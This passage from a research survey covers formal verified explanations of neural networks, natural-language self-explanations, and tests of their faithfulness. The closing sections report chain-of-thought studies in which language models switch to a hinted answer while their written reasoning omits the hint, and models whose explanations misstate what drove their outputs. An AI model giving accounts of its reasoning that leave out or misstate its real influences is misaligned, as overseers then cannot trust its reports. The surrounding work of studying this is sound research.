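This cut the computing time by 41% on digits, 36% on photographs of objects and 56% on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the explanations had 204 pixels on average instead of 409. A finished explanation for a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

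The same paper measured how often faster methods without proofs find sets of inputs that are sufficient. Anchors, a popular method based on sampling, succeeded on 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the object photographs. Another method, SIS, succeeded on 22%, 6% and 0%. The test is harsh for Anchors, which only tries to make the same output highly likely, but the results show that its explanations are usually not guarantees.

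Timeouts become the main problem in larger networks. Deletion has to keep any pixel whose check times out, so an explanation can include many pixels that nobody has shown to matter. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that sorts pixels into those it has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it couldn't decide. It lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

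They tested this on a convolutional network with about 230,000 units that replace negative numbers with zero. Under the older definition, explaining one digit took about four hours. The explanation had 452 pixels on average, all included because of timeouts. The three-way version took 74 minutes, found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left another 249 undecided. These averages cover only three images.

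To save time, FaVeX also stops testing in batches once a single pixel fails, reuses the verifier's earlier splits, and starts each search for a counterexample from the closest attempt so far. With the same verifier, this made it 3 to 16 times as fast as the batch strategy of VERIX+ on small networks and about 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast on the larger ones.

### Hundreds of pixels

People can't read a list of 224 pixels as a reason, and a picture of those pixels may not help. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation was the bottom part of the image. They concede that this explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

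Explanations are large partly because the network's output depends on many pixels. An explanation of why an image is a 1 and not a 3 has to include blank areas, because ink there would turn the 1 into a 3. Freeing features in a better order can also make explanations much smaller. For a small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues' explanations averaged 737 features with one order and 352 with another, which first frees the features that could do the least harm to the prediction. In one of their digit images, the pixels with counterexamples showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another.

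Sufficient reasons are much easier to read when the features have names. Ignatiev and colleagues explained why four networks classified a member of the US Congress as a Republican, using only three to five of the 16 recorded votes. The method could run on the concept values in a neuro-symbolic car and return "pedestrian" alone as a sufficient reason, but the explanation would again depend on the concept names.

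### Small changes and impossible images

In the original definition, the free features can take any value. The later image experiments restrict them to a small range around the actual value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FAME sets this range at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The resulting explanation can leave out what decided the output. Suppose a driving network stops because a lamp is red. Changing the lamp's pixels by 1% can't make it green, so the verifier may well free all of them. The proof would then show only that slightly different reds also lead to "stop".

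If no change within the range can change the output, even the empty set is a sufficient reason. Boumazouza and colleagues left images where this happened out of their averages. Defenders can reply that small changes are the relevant ones for sensor noise or deliberate tampering, and that the guarantee is exact as long as the range is stated with it. That seems right, but it means these explanations describe how stable an output is better than they explain why the network gave it.

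Other kinds of explanation extend the guarantee to more inputs. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe a network with three inputs between 0 and 4, which assigns the input (1, 1, 3) to class 1. A sufficient reason is that x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, whatever the value of x₂. An interval explanation allows x₁ to be anywhere from 1 to 4 and x₃ anywhere from 3 to 4. A formula they call a space explanation, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, covers still more inputs and shows that a higher value of either x₁ or x₃ can make up for a lower value of the other. Such formulas are more general, but they can get complicated and harder to read.

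When the range is wide, most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the verifier may keep a pixel only because of a counterexample that no camera would produce. Kolárik and colleagues limit each feature to its range in the training data, since a network behaves unpredictably far outside it, but a picture of static can stay within those limits. People could add rules that exclude impossible combinations in medical or financial records, but no one has a formula for what counts as a realistic photograph. Anchors avoids the problem by sampling from a chosen distribution, but it doesn't produce a proof. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A safety engineer may want to know about inputs that an attacker could construct, while a driver who asks why the car stopped probably doesn't.

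### Thirty reasons for one decision

One output can have many minimal reasons. Shih and colleagues found 30 for classifying a single voting record as Republican, and even the two shortest contained nine votes each. All 30 are true of the same classifier, unlike the bird formulas, which changed with retraining.

Ignatiev and colleagues suggest listing several reasons, or letting users state which features they would prefer to see. Preferences can be abused, however. If a lender's model rejects an applicant for two separate reasons, one involving income and the other a postcode, the lender could show only the income reason and still prove that it was sufficient. Contrastive explanations give some protection because each would have to include at least one feature from each reason, so the applicant would learn that a higher income alone would not have changed the decision.

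Like importance scores, sufficient reasons do not show how the network used the inputs. Two networks with identical outputs have the same sufficient reasons, even if they calculate those outputs differently.

### How far the proofs can reach

Verifying a network is NP-complete, and the deletion algorithm needs one check for every feature. Finding a minimum explanation is even harder, since it is among the problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most likely stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Shih and colleagues avoid repeated checks by compiling the classifier into a decision diagram, but compilation is NP-hard and the diagram can be exponentially large.

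If someone stops the deletion algorithm early, the features that remain fixed are still a sufficient reason, though perhaps a large one. The algorithm is therefore more useful in practice than these worst-case results suggest, since people can choose how long to wait for a shorter explanation.

A more serious limitation is that these methods are far from handling large language models. The largest network in the FaVeX tests had 17 million weights, whereas large language models have billions. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME finished, but its full procedure freed only 241 of 1,024 pixels on average, because the bounds get looser with depth.

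Text is harder still because a word can't change by 1%. The natural range is every possible replacement, and most replacements produce nonsense. The output is also usually a long passage rather than one of ten classes, and it isn't clear which changes to it should count. Bassan and colleagues discuss an extension to language and expect their method to improve as verifiers do. That is plausible for small text classifiers. For the models people talk to, researchers can delete or replace words and check whether the answer changes, but such tests cover only the cases they try.

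## Training and prompting models to explain themselves in words

Formal proofs don't yet work for large language models, but people can ask these models to explain an output in words. The reply is a natural-language explanation, and it is also a self-explanation if the output is the model's own. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses "natural-language explanation" only for text that justifies a system's own prediction, not for text that one model writes about another.

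Much of the research uses the entailment task. A model receives two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis. It has to output "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Take this pair:

- Premise: "A man plays guitar on stage."
- Hypothesis: "A man is performing music."

The correct label is entailment, and a good explanation is "playing guitar is performing music". The main argument for using sentences is that highlighting words, here "guitar" and "music", would leave out the common knowledge that connects them.

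### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Write x for the input, y for the answer and z for the explanation. The sign ~ means that the model draws what is on the left from the probabilities on the right. Sun distinguishes three orders:

- **Answer, then explanation:** y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- **Explanation, then answer:** z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)
- **Both together:** (y, z) ~ p(y, z | x)

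If the model answers first, the explanation can't have influenced the answer, because it didn't exist yet. The model outputs "entailment" for the guitar pair and then writes a sentence to go with that label. The sentence may describe how the model chose the label, but nothing in the design ensures that it does.

Explaining first can guarantee that the input affects the answer only through the explanation, provided the second step doesn't receive the input, so that y ~ p(y | z). A separate model then receives "playing guitar is performing music" and must choose a label from that text alone, much as a concept bottleneck model computes its output from the concepts alone. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, describe such pipelines as faithful by construction, with caveats. The first model may implicitly have to choose a label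 before it can write a suitable explanation, and the text won't show how it chose. The second model could also infer the label from the phrasing, for instance by treating every "does not imply" as neutral. If the second model receives the input as well, the guarantee no longer holds, because it can ignore the explanation.

Training a model to produce a label and an explanation together does not guarantee that the two are closely connected. WT5, described in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021), was an early model of this kind, built on the text-to-text model T5. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn to label inputs and to imitate human explanations without using the same information for both. They quote a warning from WT5's creators that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". A model that writes one word at a time also has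 to produce either the label or the explanation first. The joint probability of label y and explanation z given input x, p(y, z | x), equals both p(y | x) p(z | x, y) and p(z | x) p(y | x, z), so the formula allows either order.

Chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For the guitar pair, it might be "The man plays guitar. Playing guitar makes music. So he is performing music", followed by "entailment". Sun writes this as r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r), where r is the reasoning. This is the explanation-first order with the input still available, though *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* groups it with the joint methods because the answer depends on both the input and the reasoning. Researchers introduced chain of thought to make answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. The reasoning can affect the answer because the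 model computes the answer from everything written so far, but the model may also get "entailment" directly from the two sentences without using the reasoning.

### Learning from human sentences

The bird system of Hendricks and colleagues named the species before explaining its answer. A classifier that was right about 84% of the time chose the name, and a text generator then wrote a sentence from the name and the image features. Training rewarded the generator for sentences that identified the species and penalized it for departing from human descriptions. In the final test, two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five generators for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 would be perfect. The second-best generator, at 2.92, received only the species name and not the photograph, so it wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. This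 margin is thin, and there were only two judges.

A wrong label could also mislead the generator. When the researchers labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow "painted bunting", the sentence included colours that the bird didn't have. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a model that checks whether each phrase matches something in the image. This makes the sentence more likely to describe the bird correctly, but not more likely to describe how the classifier reached its decision.

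The standard collection for text became *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), in which 6,325 crowdworkers explained the labels in an existing entailment dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. About 11% of the explanations followed empty templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and workers redid those. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the error rate was still almost 10%, and it was nearly 20% for pairs labeled as entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason.

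Camburu and colleagues then trained networks in two orders and graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

| Order | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention to the input words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced much better explanations. The order may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers selected the answer-first network for the accuracy of its labels and the other two for the quality of their text. They used the strict version of explaining first, which suited this dataset because workers had been asked for explanations that made sense on their own, and a network could recover the label from a human explanation 96.83% of the time.

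Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E, a set of human explanations for multiple-choice questions. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Rajani and colleagues trained one language model to write such explanations from the question and the choices, and another to answer using the question and the explanation. Accuracy on the development set rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6% with them. On the test set it reached 64.7%, ten points above the best earlier system, though people score 95.3%. With human explanations supplied at test time, accuracy was 89.8%, but this comparison is unfair because the people who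 wrote them had been given the answers.

Here the answering model still received the question as input. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how well T5 models could predict the correct label when trained on explanations without the question. CoS-E has versions with three and five answer choices per question.

| What the labelling model receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 choices | CoS-E, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
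| Human explanation and input | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human explanation | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Explanation from a joint model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Explanation from a model that explains first | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

Even with perfect human explanations, accuracy falls by up to 12 points when the question is missing, so the strict version of explaining first discards information the task needs. The joint model's explanations also indicate the right label better than those from a model that never learned the labels. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers images and text, likewise notes that explaining first made both answers and explanations worse on CoS-E. The strict guarantee therefore lowers accuracy, and most later systems do not provide it.

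Explanations for images developed in a similar way. *e-ViL* (2021) compared four models on three datasets, including e-SNLI-VE, which applies the entailment task to pictures and has over 430,000 examples. The paper's own best model combined a network for images and text with GPT-2, which wrote the explanation. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) describes how the benchmark scores answers by accuracy and explanations by human ratings, which measure plausibility.

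### Why sounding human proves little

Like the onlookers' sentences about driving, the e-SNLI explanations give people's reasons for a label, not a network's.

Shortcuts are common in this task. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that received only the hypothesis, and it still got 66 of 100 labels right. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. If a network trained on human explanations outputs "entailment" for the guitar pair because the hypothesis contains no such word, it might well still write "playing guitar is performing music". This would match the human explanation word for word but give the wrong reason for the network's output.

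When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, fewer than 7 in 100 were correct. It is therefore fair to infer that a network that regularly writes correct explanations uses the premise to write them. But its label can still come from the shortcut of relying on the hypothesis alone, unless the network is designed to predict the label from the explanation.

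The usual measures of how closely an explanation resembles human ones are poor. BLEU scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a human reference. The answer-first network's explanations scored 22.40, almost the same as one person's explanations scored against other people's (22.51), yet only about a third of them were correct. There are many good ways to explain the same label, and a wrong explanation may differ from a right one by a single word. Wiegreffe and colleagues left BLEU out of their evaluation because it measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

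### Explanations on request

Until around 2020, a system that explained its answers needed thousands of human explanations to learn from. Instruction-tuned language models, which are trained to follow many kinds of requests, need only a prompt. The user can also choose the form of the explanation. For example, the model can name the words that mattered most, blank them out, or rewrite the input so that its answer would change (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*). The model can explain a long passage of its own text as readily as a label, while methods designed for single predictions struggle with long passages.

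The models gained fluency and range, but their explanations did not become more faithful. Doi and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that self-explanations were often unfaithful in every style tested. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a separate tool, rather than the model's own account, to score how much each part of the input affected the answer, and then puts the highest-scoring parts into words. Other researchers have tried to bring such evidence into the explanation as the model writes it.

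### Guiding the text with highlighted words

G-TEx, from Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, does this in four steps:

1. Train a model, T5 or the similar BART, to predict labels only.
2. Find the attention head, one of the units that weight the words against each other, that matters most for the label. Use its weights to highlight single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases.
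3. Turn the highlights into a graph, with a node for every word and lines between highlighted ones. For the guitar pair, a line might connect "plays guitar" and "performing music".
4. Insert a layer three-quarters of the way through the part of the model that reads the input. This layer updates each word's activation using the average activation of its neighbours in the graph. Then train the whole model to write both the label and the explanation.

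The faithfulness test inserts random adjectives into the input. If an insertion changes the answer and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The table compares ordinary training with G-TEx using single highlighted words, and its middle column can be calculated from the other two. ComVE is a task in which the model picks the statement that goes against common sense.

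| Model and task | Unfaithful, of all inputs | Inputs whose answer changed | Unfaithful, of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 17.7% → 11.1% | 37% → 33% | 47.7% → 33.8% |
| BART, e-SNLI | 22.5% → 14.8% | 39% → 33% | 57.7% → 44.7% |
| T5, ComVE | 69.0% → 57.5% | 75% → 63% | 92.4% → 90.5% |
| BART, ComVE | 70.5% → 58.3% | 77% → 66% | 91.1% → 87.9% |

Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 12.18%", which is the percentage-point drop in the last row. Most of that drop happened because the insertions changed fewer answers, which means the model was steadier, not that its explanations were more faithful. When an answer did change, the explanation still left out the inserted word about nine times in ten. The e-SNLI results are better evidence of improved faithfulness because the explanations improved even among the changed answers. With T5 on ComVE, highlighting pairs of words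 or phrases raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 69% to between 76% and 77%, so the choice of highlight matters a good deal.

The method also depends on attention weights showing which parts of the input mattered, though other researchers have disputed that they do. Yuan and colleagues chose attention weights because they did better than other kinds of highlight in earlier faithfulness tests. Another weakness is that the highlights come from the model before its last round of training, which changes its parameters. G-TEx also works only with models that have a separate encoder for reading the input, such as T5 and BART, and most current language models don't have one.

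### Explaining doubt

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, which explains a fact-checking model's uncertainty about its verdict by pointing to conflicts in the evidence. Giving the uncertainty only as a percentage doesn't help a fact-checker decide what to look up next. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and outputs "supports", "refutes" or "neutral".

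CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 1.05. CLUE then uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model connects strongly, and another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three highest-scoring pairs go into the prompt, with an instruction to explain how they affect the model's confidence. While the model writes its explanation, a second version of CLUE also multiplies the weight on every word outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 in 100 attention heads.

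Sun and colleagues scored the explanations by inserting random words and calculating the correlation between how much a word changed the entropy and whether the explanation mentioned it. Across three models and two collections of claims, ordinary prompting gave correlations from −0.13 to −0.03, so its explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words. CLUE gave 0.005 to 0.089 with the prompt alone and 0.020 to 0.102 with the intervention. CLUE's correlations were all positive but weak, and even the best explanations covered only 44% of the phrase pairs supplied.

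Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from CLUE and one from ordinary prompting. For overall quality, they put CLUE first 68% of the time and ordinary prompting 33% of the time. These percentages appear to pool the two CLUE explanations, in which case ranking at random would put CLUE first 67% of the time. CLUE came first more often for helpfulness (73%) and for avoiding redundancy (76%), which is some sign of a real preference on those points. People slightly preferred the CLUE version without the intervention, although it was less faithful than the version with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the intervention ties the text to fragments of phrases, which makes it less natural to read.

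### Training on the words that mattered

Nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful, so Doi and colleagues built an approximate one from each model's own behaviour. They blank out the words of an input one at a time and record how far the probability of the model's answer falls:

influence of w = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without w)

The model learns to give the word with the largest fall as its explanation. For example, if blanking out "guitar" lowers the score for "entailment" the most, the model learns to reply "guitar" when asked for the most important word. Training also uses the same word for two other styles of explanation, in which the model either writes out the input with that word blanked out or changes the word so that the answer flips.

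They trained two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model with 7 or 13 billion weights, on 50,000 such examples at a time. An explanation passes if editing the input as it indicates changes the model's answer in a fresh session. Across two models, three tasks and three styles, the pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations and fell in three. The smaller model's pass rate for naming the key word in sentiment judgements rose from 12% to 30%. The largest gain was from 5% to 42%, for the larger model rewriting news headlines. Training on the correct labels instead made the models better at the tasks, but most pass rates stayed flat or fell.

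A pass rate of 30% is low, but the constructed explanations themselves passed only 34% of the time on the same task. The test is strict because often no single word can change the answer when the other words are enough to support it. Some improvement was to be expected, since the training method and the test both blank out words and check the effect on the answer.

Some of the gains carried over to explanation styles and tasks the models had not been trained on. A model trained to name key words also got better at rewriting sentences to flip its answer. Training on sentiment raised the pass rate for naming key words by about 7 points in the entailment task and about 4 points in news topics. With the other two styles, the gains mostly failed to carry over to new tasks. These results cover only single words or small edits, and it is untested whether the training would make a free-form sentence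 such as "playing guitar is performing music" more faithful.

### Do explanations improve the answers?

CoS-E showed that explanations can raise accuracy when a model learns from them. Today people more often use in-context learning, which puts a few solved examples into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an explanation to each of six examples helps. The table gives the average accuracy of four language models. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini wrote the explanations used in the last two columns.

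| Benchmark | Examples only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
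| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

Explanations helped a lot with sarcasm and logic, but hardly at all with the two tasks that have human explanations. A model's own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, asking the model to reason step by step, without any examples, reached 80.9%, higher than every column here. The content of the explanations seems to matter, since swapping them between examples usually lowered accuracy.

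The researchers chose examples that the model had got wrong and gave it the correct answer before asking for an explanation. The model's "own explanations" therefore justify answers that it had not given.

Dhaini and colleagues also checked whether more faithful explanations make better examples. They scored each model's own explanations with two automatic faithfulness tests and compared the highest-scoring ones with a random choice. Accuracy rose by about one point on average with either test. When they chose the lowest-scoring explanations instead, accuracy fell by about four points. With one of the tests, this whole loss came from mathematics, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five benchmarks, the lowest-scoring explanations on that test raised accuracy by almost three points on average. The two tests also gave opposite results for about half of the explanations, so it is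 hard to say which ones were faithful.

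## Testing whether a written explanation matches the model's reasons

Because nobody can look up a model's real reasons and compare them with its explanation, researchers change something, such as the input, the reasoning text or the model itself, and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should. Most of these tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Simulatability, a separate approach, measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other outputs.

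### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the output of the best explanation-first network trained on e-SNLI. The search has four steps:

1. Take an explanation that the network has written.
2. Write contradictory versions of it, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
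3. Give each version and the original premise to a second network, trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
4. Run the first network on the new hypothesis, and check whether it writes one of the contradictory explanations.

For a premise about a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair, the network labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". It labelled "The guy is outside" as a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

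Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct contradictions, of which an estimated 443 came from realistic hypotheses. The researchers found none when they searched by hand.

A contradiction between two explanations means that at least one misdescribes how the network chose its label, or that the network chose badly at least once, but it doesn't show which. Both explanations can be faithful. For example, a network might recognise the dog in a photograph while processing one question, miss it while processing another, and correctly report each result. In this experiment, bad choices seem more likely than unfaithful explanations, because the network picks its label from the explanation alone.

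### Words that the explanation should mention

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the inserted-word test, which Yuan and colleagues used on G-TEx to catch explanations that omit a decisive word. In one case, changing the hypothesis from "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention blue.

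The test covered four types of network and three tasks, using both random insertions and insertions proposed by a trained editing network. It found an omission of this kind for 31% to 37% of the e-SNLI inputs, 43% to 52% of the ComVE inputs and 49% to 59% of the CoS-E inputs. The test tries many insertions per input and counts the input if even one fails, so these figures are not the share of all explanations that are unfaithful, and trying more insertions would raise them. Networks that wrote an explanation without first having a label did no better than networks that wrote one to fit a label, and usually did slightly worse.

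The inserted word might also act indirectly, for example by making the network put more weight on "tall". Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check.

A model can also pass the test without revealing anything, by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. They measure a word's influence as half the sum of the changes in the label probabilities,

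½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of label y before and after the insertion. Adding "joyous" to a sentence about four horses gave an influence of 0.7 on whether the horses were scrawny, and the explanation did mention that they were joyous. The final score, like the one used for CLUE, is the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it.

The two measures can rank tasks very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first:

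| Task | Explanation omitted a decisive word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Common-sense statements (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA's explanations do best on the original test and worst on the new one. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention the decisive words along with many others.

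Correlation also has a weakness. As Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, it depends on how often inserted words change the answer, even when the explanations are equally informative. Suppose explanations mention 60% of the words that change the answer and 20% of the words that don't. The correlation is about 0.41 if half of all insertions change the answer, but only 0.10 if one in a hundred does. Their alternative measure depends only on the two percentages. It also combines results from prompts that ask for short and long explanations, so a model doesn't score lower for being brief.

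Across 75 models with up to 72 billion weights, larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations on every measure the researchers considered. Large models still fail on individual inputs. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% when asked whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

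### Changing a whole concept

Someone reading a model's assessment of a job applicant would usually rather know whether the applicant's sex affected it than whether a single adjective did. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in an input that most affect the model's answers with the concepts that the model's explanations mention. If changing the applicant's sex often changed the recommendation but the explanations mentioned only experience, the comparison would show that they had left out the applicant's sex.

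*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models to choose their top three factors from a fixed list, so no one has to interpret free text. It then tests each factor for sufficiency and necessity. A factor is sufficient to the extent that the model keeps its answer when that factor stays and the other changeable information is removed. It is necessary to the extent that the answer depends on keeping it. A factor can be sufficient without being necessary, as with the car that faces both a pedestrian and a red light. The models' rankings partly agreed with the test results, but their top three were not reliably the three strongest factors by either criterion.

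### Cues that the explanation leaves out

The best-known evidence that chain of thought can leave out a model's reasons comes from tests that add a hint to a question. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 to study reasoning models. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the problem with the question of what 3! equals. The correct answer is 6, but after a hint that it is 3, a model might write "3! = 3" and choose 3 without mentioning the hint.

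Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models, three sets of questions and three cues. The cues were the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking the answer. When a cue changed a model's answer, the written reasoning omitted the cue at least 80% of the time, and it almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares. With two larger models, the omission rate was as low as 65% on one set of questions.

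The conclusion that such reasoning is unfaithful rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The model gives one answer without the cue and the suggested answer with it.
2. So the cue helped to cause the second answer.
3. A faithful explanation mentions whatever made that difference.
4. The model's explanation does not mention the cue.
5. So the explanation is unfaithful.

Inferring the second premise from the first is fairly safe across many questions but less so for any one question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and that even removing a comma can change an output. But Zaman and Srivastava picked the suggested answer at random from the ones the model had not chosen, so frequent switches to that answer are hard to attribute to chance.

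Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue, in which case we should not expect the model to mention it. This would be a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but an explanation that leaves out an unrecognised influence is still an inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

The fourth premise depends on who checks the text. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, and it identified only 31% of the explanations that they thought mentioned the cue. They agreed with only 36% of the mentions it reported. These errors largely cancel out in the overall rate, since the judge reported about 86% as many mentions as they found, but its verdicts on individual explanations are unreliable.

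Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any readable account must leave things out. On this view, an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete but accurate in what it mentions. They offer several kinds of evidence.

First, they sampled 128 reasoning texts per question and estimated how often at least one of k texts mentioned the cue. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% at k = 16. They take the steady rise with k as a sign of incompleteness, but the figure has to rise if any of the texts mention the cue. If each text had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of sixteen would do so 89% of the time. The figure hardly rose for the metadata and the squares. They also count this in their favour, but very rare mentions would produce the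 same flat line. The experiment does show that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally reads only one explanation.

Their second experiment separates two routes by which the cue can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the suggested answer given question x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the cue and the reasoning written in response to it. Then

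- direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect measures how the answer changes when the cue is added but the old reasoning is kept, and the indirect effect measures how it changes when the new reasoning is swapped in but the old question is kept. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning helped determine the answer rather than only justifying it afterward.

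That result is important, but it doesn't show whether the explanation matches the model's reasons. Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the reasoning text, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to describe how the model decided. In the arithmetic example, the false step "3! = 3" may well lead the model to choose 3, but a reader doesn't learn from the text that the model wrote that step because of the suggestion.

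The reply that these explanations are only incomplete weakens the general conclusion that chain of thought explains nothing, but it is a much less convincing defence of the particular explanations that fail the test. Only the cue differs between the two questions, so an explanation that leaves it out omits the most important part of why the model changed its answer.

### Editing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues proposed four such edits in 2023, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

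| Edit | New reasoning | Expected if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stops before the end | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Has an error in one step and continues from there | The answer changes |
| Filler | Consists only of dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Begins in different words and continues from there | The answer stays the same |

For example, if someone changes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, the mistake did not affect its answer.

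These tests measure causal faithfulness, and the results can mislead in both directions. A model that can do a sum without writing it down will ignore a mistake inserted into its text, even if the original text correctly described the steps it took. If the model instead copies the last number in the text, it will repeat the mistake in its answer, even if nothing else in the text influenced it. Parcalabescu and Frank add that if the reasoning barely improves accuracy, as in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the tests cannot show whether the model relied on the reasoning or the question.

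Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to explanations that had already failed the cue test. More than 20% of them passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. Many of the explanations that omitted the cue therefore still met the standard of causal faithfulness.

### Changing the model instead of the text

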